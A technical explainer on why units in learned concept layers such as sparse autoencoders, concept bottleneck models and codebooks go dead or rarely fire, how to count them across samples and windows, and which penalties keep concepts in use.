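# Dead and unused concepts in models that learn their own concepts: how they are counted, why they arise and what keeps concepts in use

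## What a learned concept layer is and what it means for a concept to be dead

A neural network turns its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers called activations and computes its output from them. A single number in these lists seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. A concept layer is meant to be more readable: each of its units should stand for one recognizable thing, such as a bone spur in an x-ray or a legal term in a text. The layer can be inside the network, so that information passes through it on the way to the output, or it can be part of a second, smaller network that uses it to describe the first network's activations.

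Each unit of a learned concept layer is a concept. A concept fires on an input when its output for that input is above zero, and it is dead when it fires on no input in a stated sample. Dead concepts are common where the layer has to find its own concepts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the same kind of layer on a range of language, vision and biology models and found that the share of dead concepts ranged from under 5% to over 95%.

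### Concepts with and without labels

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts beforehand and label the training data with them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write such a model as f(g(x)): g maps an input x to a short list of concept values, and f predicts the answer from that list alone. For knee x-rays, the list held ten clinical findings that radiologists had graded, among them bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer was the severity of arthritis. For 11,788 photographs of birds it held 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing color, and the answer was one of 200 species. When f and g train together, the quantity to minimize (the loss) is

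$$L = L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big),$$

where y is the correct answer, c_j the label for concept j, and λ a weight that sets how much the concepts count against the task.

The sum on the right has one term per concept. If the bone-spur unit gives a low value for an x-ray that shows a bone spur, its term grows and training corrects that unit, regardless of the other nine units' values. Each labeled concept therefore has its own training signal, even if it is inaccurate or contributes little to the final prediction.

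Labels are expensive, though, and *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that concepts picked by hand may not suit the network. The classifier in that paper learns its concepts from the classification task. The designer chooses only the number of concepts (20 for handwritten digits, 50 for natural photographs), and training determines what each one responds to. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its concepts by reconstructing a network's activations, and the system in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) learns them by predicting the text that comes next.

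Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) argue in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that concept layers trained with and without labels are more alike than they look. Both learn a set of directions in the space of activations and combine them with weights that are never negative, but they select the directions differently. That difference matters a lot for dead concepts because, without labels, the main loss has no term for any individual concept. It measures only how well the layer as a whole does its job, which the layer can do tolerably with many of its units unused. Rocchi and colleagues also note that many different sets of concepts rebuild the same activations equally well, so the loss does not single out one correct set.

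### The sparse autoencoder

Most of the research on dead concepts concerns sparse autoencoders. The reason for building them is that single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the example of one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It has many more concepts than the activations have entries, and it has to rebuild each activation vector from only a few of them:

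$$u = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

$$z = \text{ReLU}(u) \quad\text{or}\quad z = \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(u))$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Here x is a vector of d activations, taken from the network at one token (a word or piece of a word). The vector b, also of length d, shifts the input before encoding and shifts the result back afterwards. The encoder matrix W_enc has n rows, one per concept, with n larger than d. Row i, w_i, is the direction that concept i detects, and the i-th entry of b_enc raises or lowers the concept's score, u_i, which is called its pre-activation. The next line turns these scores into outputs z. The decoder matrix W_dec has n columns, and column i, v_i, is the direction that concept i adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it fires. Together, these columns form the dictionary.

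ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative score with zero and leaves positive scores unchanged. The L1 penalty at the end of the loss makes firing rare, which ReLU alone does not do. The penalty adds up all the outputs in z and multiplies the sum by λ, so every firing increases the loss. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used this form in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, with a single matrix for both the encoder and decoder, while Bricken and colleagues used separate matrices.

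Top-k selection, an alternative to an L1 penalty, keeps the k highest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced it for small image datasets, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models. Top-k removes the L1 term from the loss. Gao and colleagues consider this an advantage because the penalty also shrinks the outputs of concepts that should fire strongly.

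Papers in this literature use different names for the same kind of object, a learned unit with a direction and an output. Bricken and colleagues call these units "features", but call them "dead neurons" when they stop firing. Cunningham and colleagues call them "dictionary features", Gao and colleagues "latents", Makhzani and Frey "hidden units", and Wang and colleagues "concept prototypes". Rocchi and colleagues call the directions "atoms" and the list of outputs for one input a "code", while in work on codebooks a "code" is usually one of the learned vectors.

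### Dead and rarely active

The activation frequency of a concept is the share of inputs on which it fires. A dead concept never fires in the sample, while a rarely active concept fires on a very small share of inputs. Authors do not always distinguish between the two. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a dead feature as one that activates never or extremely rarely, and suggests 0.01% of inputs as a possible cutoff. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), which covers neurons in ordinary networks, uses a stricter definition. It defines a neuron as inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and as dead if it becomes inactive during training and stays inactive.

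The choice of definition can greatly change the share of concepts counted as dead. In a replication published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found no dead concepts in one dictionary by the strict definition. But more than half of its concepts fired on fewer than one input in 10,000, so they would count as dead by the review's cutoff. Bricken and colleagues had also found a cluster of concepts in their own dictionaries that fired about once in ten million tokens, and they could interpret almost none of them. They had hoped that every unit would be either meaningful or completely dead, and they described some of this cluster as de facto dead.

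### Two ways to stay silent

One of two reasons a concept's output can stay at zero is that its score is negative on every input, so ReLU always sets it to zero. Simon and colleagues call this dead-by-ReLU. It can happen in any layer with a ReLU or a similar threshold, and is especially likely when the activations contain a large constant offset that pushes some scores far below zero from the start.

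Under top-k selection, a concept can also have a positive score and still never rank among the top k on any input. Such a concept is dead-by-TopK, and this depends on the other concepts' scores as much as on its own. Makhzani and Frey had already described the cause. When k is small, the first few passes through the data assign particular units to particular groups of examples. Those units are then selected again and the updates strengthen them further, while the remaining units get no adjustment. Makhzani and Frey's remedy was to start with a large k, such as 100, at which every unit has a fair chance of selection, and to lower it steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

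### Why a silent concept does not learn

Training changes each weight according to the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. For the encoder row of concept i on one input, the chain rule splits the gradient into three factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\cdot\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial u_i}\cdot\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial w_i} = \big(-2\,v_i\cdot(x-\hat{x}) + \lambda\big)\cdot g_i\cdot (x - b)$$

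Under top-k selection, λ is zero. The first factor measures whether the loss would fall if the concept fired more strongly, and the last is the shifted input. The middle factor, g_i, is 1 if the concept fires and 0 if it is silent, because a small change in a score that ReLU or top-k has removed leaves the output at zero. The product is therefore zero whenever the concept is silent, however useful the concept might have been.

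For example, suppose x = (2, 1), all biases are zero, and top-k selection with k = 1 keeps one of three concepts.

| Concept | Encoder row w | Score u | Output z | Decoder column v | ∂L/∂z | g | Gradient on w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | (4, 2) |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| C | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Only A fires. The reconstruction is (3, 0), the error x − x̂ is (−1, 1), and the loss is 2. B has a positive score but ranks second, while C has a negative score and would output zero under ReLU alone. For both, ∂L/∂z is −2, so adding a little output from either to A's would reduce the loss. For example, adding B's score of 1 would reduce the loss from 2 to 1. But because neither B nor C fires, this gradient does not reach their encoder rows.

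One training step with a learning rate of 0.1, with the decoder held fixed for simplicity, moves A's row from (1, 1) to (0.6, 0.8) and lowers its score to 2. The reconstruction becomes (2, 0) and A's gradient becomes zero. Further training on this input changes nothing, and the remaining error is (0, 1), which is B's direction. B and C have not moved.

Getting no gradient from a single input is normal for a concept in a sparse layer, since most concepts should be silent most of the time. Training averages the gradient over many inputs, so B is still updated if it fires on just one of them. A dead concept fires on none, so its encoder weights get no gradient. Its entry in b_enc gets none either, because that gradient is also multiplied by g_i, which is zero. The gradient of its decoder column is proportional to z_i, which is zero too. Sharing one matrix between encoder and decoder, as Cunningham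 and colleagues do, does not help, because both contributions to the shared weights are zero.

The concept may still fire again, because other weights keep changing and may change its score or rank. In experiments by Simon and colleagues, concepts that had scored too low to be selected by top-k mostly came back as the live concepts' scores fell, whereas concepts with permanently negative scores came back only through slow changes in the shared vector b.

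### What dead concepts cost

Dead concepts waste computation, because the encoder calculates a score for every concept on every input, including those that never fire. Gao and colleagues report that large numbers of dead concepts also make the reconstruction substantially worse.

Dead concepts also make the dictionary smaller than its nominal size. Simon and colleagues point out that a dictionary of 32,000 concepts can represent at most 9,600 if 70% are dead. Adding more units is a poor way to make up the difference. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that tripling the dictionary for Qwen3-8B, an open language model, from about 16,000 concepts to about 49,000 raised the dead share from 77.4% to 89.4%. The number of live concepts rose from roughly 3,700 to 5,200, or about 40%, for three times the units. A dictionary of the original size that scored concepts by angle, ignoring the length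 of the activation vector, had only 28.2% dead, which left more than 11,000 live. These runs were short, at 50 million tokens, but they are evidence against the idea that the standard dictionary had run out of concepts to find.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares the number of units in a sparse autoencoder with the number of concepts that a layer of the network contains. If there are too many units, some must go unused or repeat others, and a dead concept may do little harm beyond wasting computation. If there are too few, either some concepts go unrepresented or single units have to cover several. When many units die, an autoencoder that started with too many can end up with too few, and the live concepts then mix meanings again, which the autoencoder was meant to prevent.

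This last harm is harder to measure than the other two. Huang and colleagues found that an extra loss that kept concepts active raised the average interpretability of their layer on longer training runs. But inactive concepts tended to have low interpretability scores, so the average could rise without any active concept becoming more interpretable. They also found better evidence of harm: without the extra loss, the layer's coverage of a set of known user attributes, such as marital status, declined as training went on.

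### Duplicates and concepts that fire on almost everything

A layer with few dead concepts can still have a small working vocabulary, because live concepts can repeat one another. Zhang and Wang treat avoiding duplicates and avoiding dead units as separate requirements, and they describe a pattern, "feature sharding", in which meeting the second undermines the first: several concepts fire on different inputs but add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction. In a dictionary of about 65,000 concepts for the small language model Pythia-160M, one concept fired on the definite article and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Both are alive by any count, yet their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 would mean identical), and adding either direction to the model's activations had much the same effect on its output.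 A training penalty on dead concepts could favor such splitting, because splitting makes unused units fire without adding a new direction.

Other concepts fire so often that they hardly look like concepts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a concept dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether dense concepts were an accident of training, they removed the directions these concepts covered from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. Far fewer dense concepts appeared than when they removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary concepts. Some dense concepts tracked a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others tracked its part of speech. It is reasonable for such information to be present nearly all the time.

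Simon and colleagues describe a less useful kind of live concept. A large constant offset in the activations can make a concept fire on every input if its direction lines up with the offset, and can keep a concept that points the opposite way from ever firing. The concept that always fires is alive and has the highest possible activation frequency, but it provides no more information about the input than a dead concept does.

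## How to count dead and rarely used concepts

The share of dead concepts depends heavily on the inputs used to measure it. The same dictionary can appear to have many dead concepts over 100,000 tokens and almost none over 100 million. A careful count therefore fixes several choices in advance and reports them with the result:

1. Fix the sample: the corpus, the number of inputs and the way to draw them. For text, this includes the length of each passage and how many tokens to take from it.
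2. Fix the firing threshold. The usual choice is any output above zero, after ReLU or top-k selection has acted.
3. Fix the window, which is the number of inputs on which a concept must stay silent to count as dead. After training, the window can be the whole sample. During training, it is the most recent stretch of inputs.
4. Count each concept's firings and divide by the number of inputs to get its activation frequency.
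5. Plot the frequencies on a log scale, and report the dead share together with the sample, threshold and window.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with known concepts, counts this way, using zero as the threshold and the whole evaluation set as the window.

The threshold is harder to apply with BatchTopK, a variant of top-k selection that *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses for its autoencoders. BatchTopK keeps the nK highest scores across a batch of n inputs. A concept can therefore fire on an input in one batch but not on the same input in another, so its firing count also depends on how the inputs are batched.

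### Reading the histogram

Activation frequencies range over many orders of magnitude, so the plot needs a log scale. In one dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, the histogram had peaks near 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000. On a linear axis, both would fall in the leftmost bar. Zero has no logarithm, so dead concepts need a separate bar or number.

The left peak in Bricken and colleagues' histograms is a cluster of barely active, mostly uninterpretable concepts, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) later attributed to the L1 penalty. A count of dead concepts alone would miss this cluster. Bricken and colleagues used each histogram to check how many concepts the autoencoder had recovered and how rare the rarest of them was. They found these measures a decent guide to their own impression of a dictionary's quality.

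A dictionary's width affects its histogram of activation frequencies, so comparing dictionaries of different widths needs care. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of sparse autoencoders for the open language model Llama-3.1-8B, reports that wider dictionaries have histograms shifted toward lower frequencies. This happens because the same total activation frequency is spread over more concepts. If top-k selection lets 50 concepts fire on each token, the activation frequencies add up to 50, so the average is about 1 in 655 for 32,768 concepts and about 1 in 2,600 for four times as many. A fixed cutoff for "rarely active", such as 1 in 10,000, will therefore tend to include more concepts in the wider dictionary even if its training went equally well.

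### How the answer depends on sample size

A concept with activation frequency p stays silent on N independent inputs with probability

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

A concept that fires on 1 input in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.44 of never firing in a single batch of 8,192 inputs. A count based on that batch would wrongly classify nearly half of all such concepts as dead. A much larger sample has the same problem with rarer concepts. A concept that fires on 1 token in 10 million has a probability of about 0.37 of never firing in a sample of 10 million tokens.

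To have a 95% chance of seeing a concept with frequency p fire at least once, we need a sample of about 3/p inputs. That is 30,000 inputs for the more common concept above and 30 million for the rarer one. If a concept doesn't fire on any of 10 million independent tokens, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its frequency is below about 3 in 10 million, but not that it never fires.

For a whole dictionary, the expected dead count is

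$$E[D_N] = D_0 + \sum_{i\,:\,p_i>0} (1-p_i)^N,$$

where D₀ is the number of concepts that would never fire however long the sample. The sum shrinks as N grows, so the measured dead count falls toward D₀. It is therefore useful to repeat the count on progressively larger parts of the sample. If the dead share is still falling at the end, the sample is too small to separate dead concepts from rare ones. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related check, which splits the sample in half and tests whether each concept's firing rate is similar in both halves.

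A sample long enough for a small dictionary may be too short for a large one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million concepts, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. In each, fewer than 300 concepts fired on an average token. Dead concepts were counted over 10 million tokens, so a concept could fire on average at most about 2,900 times in the smallest dictionary and about 89 times in the largest. A concept 100 times rarer than average would fire about 29 times in the smallest dictionary but less than once in the largest. The share of dead concepts rose from roughly 2% in the smallest dictionary to 65% in the largest. Some of this increase may come from rare concepts that the sample missed, and only a longer count could show how much.

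### Why correlated tokens make matters worse

The formula assumes independent inputs, but neighboring tokens in a text are far from independent. A concept for Arabic script may stay inactive through thousands of English documents and then fire on many tokens in a row when an Arabic passage begins.

Suppose a concept fires on a fraction p of tokens, in bursts of m tokens. A sample of N tokens in continuous passages then contains about pN/m bursts, so the probability that the concept never fires in the sample is roughly e^(−pN/m), instead of e^(−pN) for independent firings. If the concept fires on 1 in a million tokens and the sample has 10 million tokens, this probability is about 0.00005 with independent firings and 0.37 with bursts of ten tokens. With these bursts, the sample is only as useful for detecting the concept as 1 million independently drawn tokens.

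Taking fewer tokens from each of many passages helps with the count. Bricken and colleagues drew 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled them so that each batch came from diverse contexts. They also list too many tokens per passage as one of the things that seem to increase the number of dead concepts during training, so repetitive data may affect training as well as the count.

Wang, Yang and colleagues measure this kind of clustering with "persistence lift", which is the probability that a concept fires in both of two adjacent passages from one document, minus the same probability for passages of matching length from different documents. They treat a high value as a good sign, because a concept that tracks a topic should persist as long as the topic does. For counting dead and rarely used concepts, though, a high value means the number of documents in the sample matters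 more than the number of tokens.

Concepts can also be correlated with one another. In Neel Nanda's replication, a single input made 95% of the ultra-rare concepts fire. Correlation does not change the expected dead count, but it makes the count vary much more between samples, because one unusual input can make a large group of concepts fire at once.

### The windows researchers use

The table lists windows from several papers, with the probability that a live concept of a given frequency would count as dead. These probabilities are calculated for independent tokens, so the true ones are probably higher.

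| Window | Where used | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | *Llama Scope* | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1 million tokens | Huang and colleagues | under 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 5 million tokens | Wang, Yang and colleagues | under 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.61 |
| 10 million tokens | Templeton and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.37 |
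| About 102 million activation vectors | Bricken and colleagues | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

The last window is 12,500 training steps of 8,192 vectors each. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* uses one epoch, a full pass through the training set, so the length of its window depends on the size of the dataset. *Llama Scope* treats about 10% inactive concepts as satisfactory, but acknowledges that its short window does not distinguish ultra-rare concepts from failures of training.

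Dead-concept rates measured over different numbers of tokens cannot in general be ranked. Suppose two dictionaries each have 1,000 concepts. In dictionary A, 200 concepts never fire and 800 fire on 1 token in 10,000. In dictionary B, 50 never fire, 400 fire on 1 token in a million, and 550 fire on 1 in 10,000. Over 10 million tokens, 20% of A's concepts and 5% of B's count as dead. Over 100,000 tokens, A's rate is still 20%, but B's is about 41% because most of its rare concepts have not yet fired. If one paper measured A over 10 million tokens and another measured B over 100,000, A would look better, although B has a quarter as many concepts that never fire.

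Dead shares measured over samples of different lengths can be compared when the shorter sample gave the lower share. With the weights fixed, extending a sample cannot raise the dead share, because a concept that has fired once no longer counts as dead. If 10% of a dictionary's concepts are dead over 100,000 tokens, at most 10% will be dead over any longer sample that includes those tokens. That dictionary therefore has a lower dead share than one with 65% dead over 10 million tokens, at least if the text is comparable. If the longer sample gave the lower share, the comparison remains undecided.

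The unit of the window also matters, because a window measured in tokens is much stricter for a concept that can fire only once per passage than for one that can fire on every token. Wang, Yang and colleagues compare autoencoders that encode single tokens with autoencoders that encode the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. Their training data held one billion tokens in about 5 million passages, or roughly 200 tokens per passage. A window of 5 million tokens therefore gives a token-level concept 5 million chances to fire, but a passage-level concept only about 25,000.

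### Death in training, on held-out data and on another corpus

During training, researchers count dead concepts mostly to decide when to repair them. Huang and colleagues, for example, apply an extra loss to concepts that haven't activated in the last million tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues use two windows in the same run. A concept becomes eligible for revival after 5 million tokens without activating, and a separate check of whether training is going well uses the last 10 million tokens.

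Because the weights keep changing, such a count describes the recent past rather than the current dictionary. A concept that fired at the start of the window and then died still counts as alive until the window has passed. A concept may also count as dead because its earlier weights kept it from firing, even though its current weights would let it fire. A count for judging the finished dictionary should therefore be made after training, with fixed weights, as Templeton and colleagues did.

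The count also depends on whether the inputs are new. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* counts a concept as alive only if it fires on at least one token kept out of training. This excludes concepts that respond only to particular training examples. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found a sequence of concepts that seemed to have memorized part of a stock legal phrase from software licenses. Such concepts would count as alive on any corpus with enough license files, even a held-out one, but could easily look dead on a corpus of novels.

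Sun and colleagues trained top-k autoencoders on one collection of web text, OpenWebText, and measured activation frequencies on 100 million tokens of another, C4. These collections are similar, so the change may matter little, but a larger change of data can raise or lower the measured usage. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, trained codebooks of 16,384 vectors on ImageNet, a collection of general photographs, and tested them on FFHQ, a collection of faces. With the standard training method, usage fell from 2.5% of the codebook to 1.7%. With another method, Online VQ, it rose from 22.2% to 33.2%, so some vectors that were unused on general photographs were evidently useful for faces. The share of dead concepts therefore depends on the dataset as well as the concept layer, and a concept that is dead on one dataset may still be useful on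 another.

### How evenly concepts are used

Even a perfect dead count does not show whether a few concepts do nearly all the work. In a codebook, each input picks exactly one of K vectors, so each concept has a share p_k of the inputs, and the shares add up to 1. Fang and colleagues use two measures of how the codebook is used. The usage share U is the fraction of concepts that at least one input picks, which is simply 1 minus the dead share. The effective number of concepts, which they call codebook perplexity, is

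$$C = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

The negated sum is the entropy of the shares, and a concept with a share of zero contributes nothing to it. C is K when K concepts have equal shares, and 1 when a single concept accounts for every input.

Suppose a layer has four concepts with shares 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. All four are in use, so U is 100%. The large share contributes −0.97 log 0.97 ≈ 0.030 to the entropy, and each small share contributes −0.01 log 0.01 ≈ 0.046. The total is about 0.168, so C is e^0.168 ≈ 1.2. The layer uses its four live concepts so unevenly that it is close to having only one.

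Fang and colleagues make the same point with two codebooks of ten vectors, both fully used. One has an effective number of 10.00 and the other 1.02, and they regard the second as collapsed despite its full usage. They also argue that C is not enough by itself. For example, a layer that uses only two of its four concepts, in equal shares, has C = 2 and U = 50%. A layer that uses all four, one with a share of 0.81 and the other three equally, also has C ≈ 2, but its U is 100%. Only U shows that the first layer has two dead concepts.

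A small sample also affects the two measures differently. If it missed one of the three rare concepts in the 0.97 example, U would drop from 100% to 75%, while C would drop only from about 1.18 to 1.12. A low C is therefore less likely than a low U to be due to sampling chance, but C is poor at detecting rare concepts.

In one experiment, Fang and colleagues compared training methods on identical image features, so differences in the features could not affect the result. Quantization error is the average squared distance between a feature and the codebook vector assigned to it, so a lower value is better.

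| Training method | Codebook size | Usage share | Effective number | Quantization error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4,096 | 38.2% | 1,300 | 0.305 |
| Moving average | 4,096 | 99.9% | 1,807 | 0.321 |
| Online | 4,096 | 99.0% | 1,951 | 0.276 |
| Online | 8,192 | 73.9% | 3,589 | 0.269 |

The moving-average method uses nearly every vector, but its effective number is less than half the codebook size. For the online method, doubling the codebook reduced the usage share from 99.0% to 73.9% but raised the effective number by more than 80%. The larger codebook would look worse if judged by usage share alone.

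The table also shows that usage share and effective number cannot replace a check of how well the layer does its job. The moving-average codebook scores higher than the standard one on both measures, yet its quantization error is larger. Fang and colleagues, whose proposed remedy is to match the distribution of codebook vectors to that of the features, accordingly treat quantization error as more fundamental than the other two measures and report all three.

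### When several concepts fire at once

In a sparse autoencoder, many concepts can fire on the same input, so their activation frequencies generally do not add up to 1. The formula for C still works once they are turned into shares, and there are two natural ways to do this. One is to divide each concept's number of firings by the total number of firings. The other is to divide its summed output by the summed output of all concepts. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use the summed outputs:

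$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|},$$

where z_{i,s} is the output of concept i on input s. They use the resulting effective number to estimate how many neurons a network would need to represent its concepts without overlap. They chose outputs over the size of a concept's weights partly because a dead concept can have large weights without ever being used.

The effective number of concepts can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated from firings or summed outputs. Suppose one concept fires on every input with an output of 1, and three others each fire on 1 input in 100 with an output of 10. The effective number is about 1.2 by firings and about 2.2 by summed output, because the rare concepts have large outputs when they fire. Counting firings is closer to the codebook measure, while summing outputs gives more weight to concepts that contribute a lot to the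 reconstruction.

Concepts' summed outputs are directly comparable only if their decoder columns have similar lengths. Doubling a concept's output and halving the length of its decoder column leaves the reconstruction unchanged but doubles the concept's summed output. Wang, Yang and colleagues avoid this by giving all decoder columns the same length. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each output by the length of its column.

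Wang, Yang and colleagues then divide the effective number by the number of live concepts in their sample and call the result dictionary utilization. It reached 32.5% for an autoencoder trained to predict the average activation of a neighboring passage, more than five times the figure for a standard token-level autoencoder. Because the denominator leaves out dead concepts, a dictionary with 90% dead concepts could still score 100% if the live ones had equal shares, so the dead share has to be reported alongside utilization. Dividing by the size of the full dictionary would combine the two measures, but a low value could then come from either dead concepts or unequal shares among the live ones.

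*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally concepts are used. The coefficient is 0 when all concepts are used equally and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly all the use. With about 128 concepts firing per input, a top-k autoencoder had a coefficient of 0.903, and the top tenth of its concepts produced about 86% of the total output. The paper's own method lowered the coefficient to 0.670, with about 3% of concepts dead, but explained somewhat less of the variance in the activations.

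Perfectly equal use is a doubtful goal for a sparse autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues expect the concepts in a language model to differ widely in how often they occur, so a dictionary that represents them faithfully would use its concepts unequally. For example, a concept for a particular bridge should fire less often than one for a comma.

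## Classifiers that learn their own concepts from the task

Training on class labels alone does not reward a classifier for using more concepts than it needs to predict those labels. If two groups of inputs always have the same label, merging them into one concept does not reduce accuracy, and the concept that could have distinguished them goes unused. Better optimization would not solve this, because a model with dead concepts can already have the lowest possible loss.

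### When odd and even are enough

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem with pairs of handwritten digits. The model receives two images and must predict whether the sum of the digits is odd or even. A concept extractor assigns each image one of ten values, meant to represent the digits 0 to 9, and an inference layer computes the answer from the two values. Each value acts as one concept, so a value never assigned to any image is a dead concept.

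The extractor could learn to recognize all ten digits, or it could give every even digit the value 0 and every odd digit the value 1. For the pair (7, 4), the first solution adds 7 and 4 to get 11, and the second adds 1 and 0 to get 1. Both sums are odd. The second solution is right for every pair, although eight of its ten concepts are dead. Bortolotti and colleagues call such a solution a reasoning shortcut.

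Shortcuts outnumber solutions that give each digit its own value. Suppose the designer fixes the inference layer's rule as "add the values and check whether the sum is odd". Any extractor that sends even digits to even values and odd digits to odd values predicts every label correctly. With five choices for each of ten digits, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, such extractors. Only 5! × 5! = 14,400, or 0.15%, give the ten digits ten different values. All the others have at least one dead concept.

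Letting the model learn the rule as well greatly increases the number of shortcuts. For a version of the task with only a few digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count just over 60 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 111,000 with a learned one. Most of the added shortcuts differ only in how the rule treats values that the extractor never outputs. If shortcuts that differ only in this way are counted as one, the number falls to about 130.

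These counts do not show which solution training will find, so Bortolotti and colleagues trained six models on the parity task and on ordinary addition, using the same kind of images. In the addition task, the label is the sum, so merging digits causes errors. For example, if 3 and 5 shared a concept, the pairs (3, 3) and (5, 5) would get the same prediction, although their sums are 6 and 10. The collapse score, which rises as the extractor merges more digits, was 0.01 for all six models on addition. The table gives the results for parity, where the label and concept scores are F1 scores (1 is perfect).

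| Model | Inference layer | Label score | Concept score | Collapse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | Correct rule supplied | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| CBNM | Learned polynomial | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| DSL | Learned truth table, fuzzy logic | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| DPL* | Learned truth table, probabilistic logic | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| bears* | Learned truth table, several extractors | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
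| SENN | Separate network that weights the concepts | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

If the collapse score is the share of values that go unused, a score of 0.80 corresponds to an extractor that uses two of ten values, as in the odd-even shortcut. Five of the six models collapsed to some degree on parity and none did on addition, which is strong evidence that the labels caused the collapse. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute it to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to favor simpler functions. Even DPL, which had the correct rule from the start, merged some digits. SENN kept its concepts in use, but they matched the true digits poorly, so a layer without dead concepts can still have learned the wrong ones.

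Collapse can go unnoticed until the inputs change. In a second version of the parity task, the training data included no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model could then learn two concepts, odd and even, and subtract the second value from the first. This works for every training pair but fails for the missing ones. CBNM, a concept bottleneck without concept labels, scored 0.99 on the kinds of pairs seen in training and 0.01 on the missing kind. Adding labels for all ten digits raised the score on the missing kind to only 0.40, because the model could still learn the wrong rule. With both the labels and direct training on the correct rule, that score rose to 0.97.

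### Reconstruction and entropy penalties

One remedy is to make the concepts useful for something other than predicting the labels. A reconstruction penalty does this by adding a decoder that is trained to reproduce the input from its concepts. If all the odd digits share one value, the decoder receives the same value for a 3 and a 7 and cannot reproduce both, so merging them increases the loss.

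The decoder also needs to know the handwriting style, such as slant and stroke width, which the digit's identity does not determine. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore give it extra style variables z in addition to the concepts c:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid c, z)\big].$$

In theory, perfect reconstruction forces different digits to have different concepts, but only if style and concept information stay separate. If the style variable z also contains the digit's identity, the decoder can redraw the image from z alone, and different digits can still share the same concepts.

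Without style variables, the decoder has to reconstruct the image from the concept activations alone, and a few dozen activations contain too little information to reconstruct a photograph. Wang and colleagues tested such a decoder in a version of BotCL, an image classifier that learns concepts from the classification task. This version reached 98.3% accuracy on handwritten digits, where a stroke's presence largely determines where it appears. On bird photographs it reached 69.3%, while a version that replaced reconstruction with a contrastive loss, which compares the concepts of different images, reached 74.0%.

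Entropy maximization is cheaper because it needs no decoder. It rewards a layer for spreading its use over all its concepts, and so directly raises the effective number of concepts. For k concept variables, each with m possible values, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ent}} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{H\big(p(c_i)\big)}{\log m},$$

where p(c_i) is the distribution of values averaged over the inputs and H is its entropy. In the digit task, k is 2 and m is 10. An extractor that uses only the values 0 and 1, each half the time, has a normalized entropy of log 2 / log 10 ≈ 0.30 and a loss of 0.70. If the ten digits are equally common, an extractor that recognizes all of them has a loss of zero.

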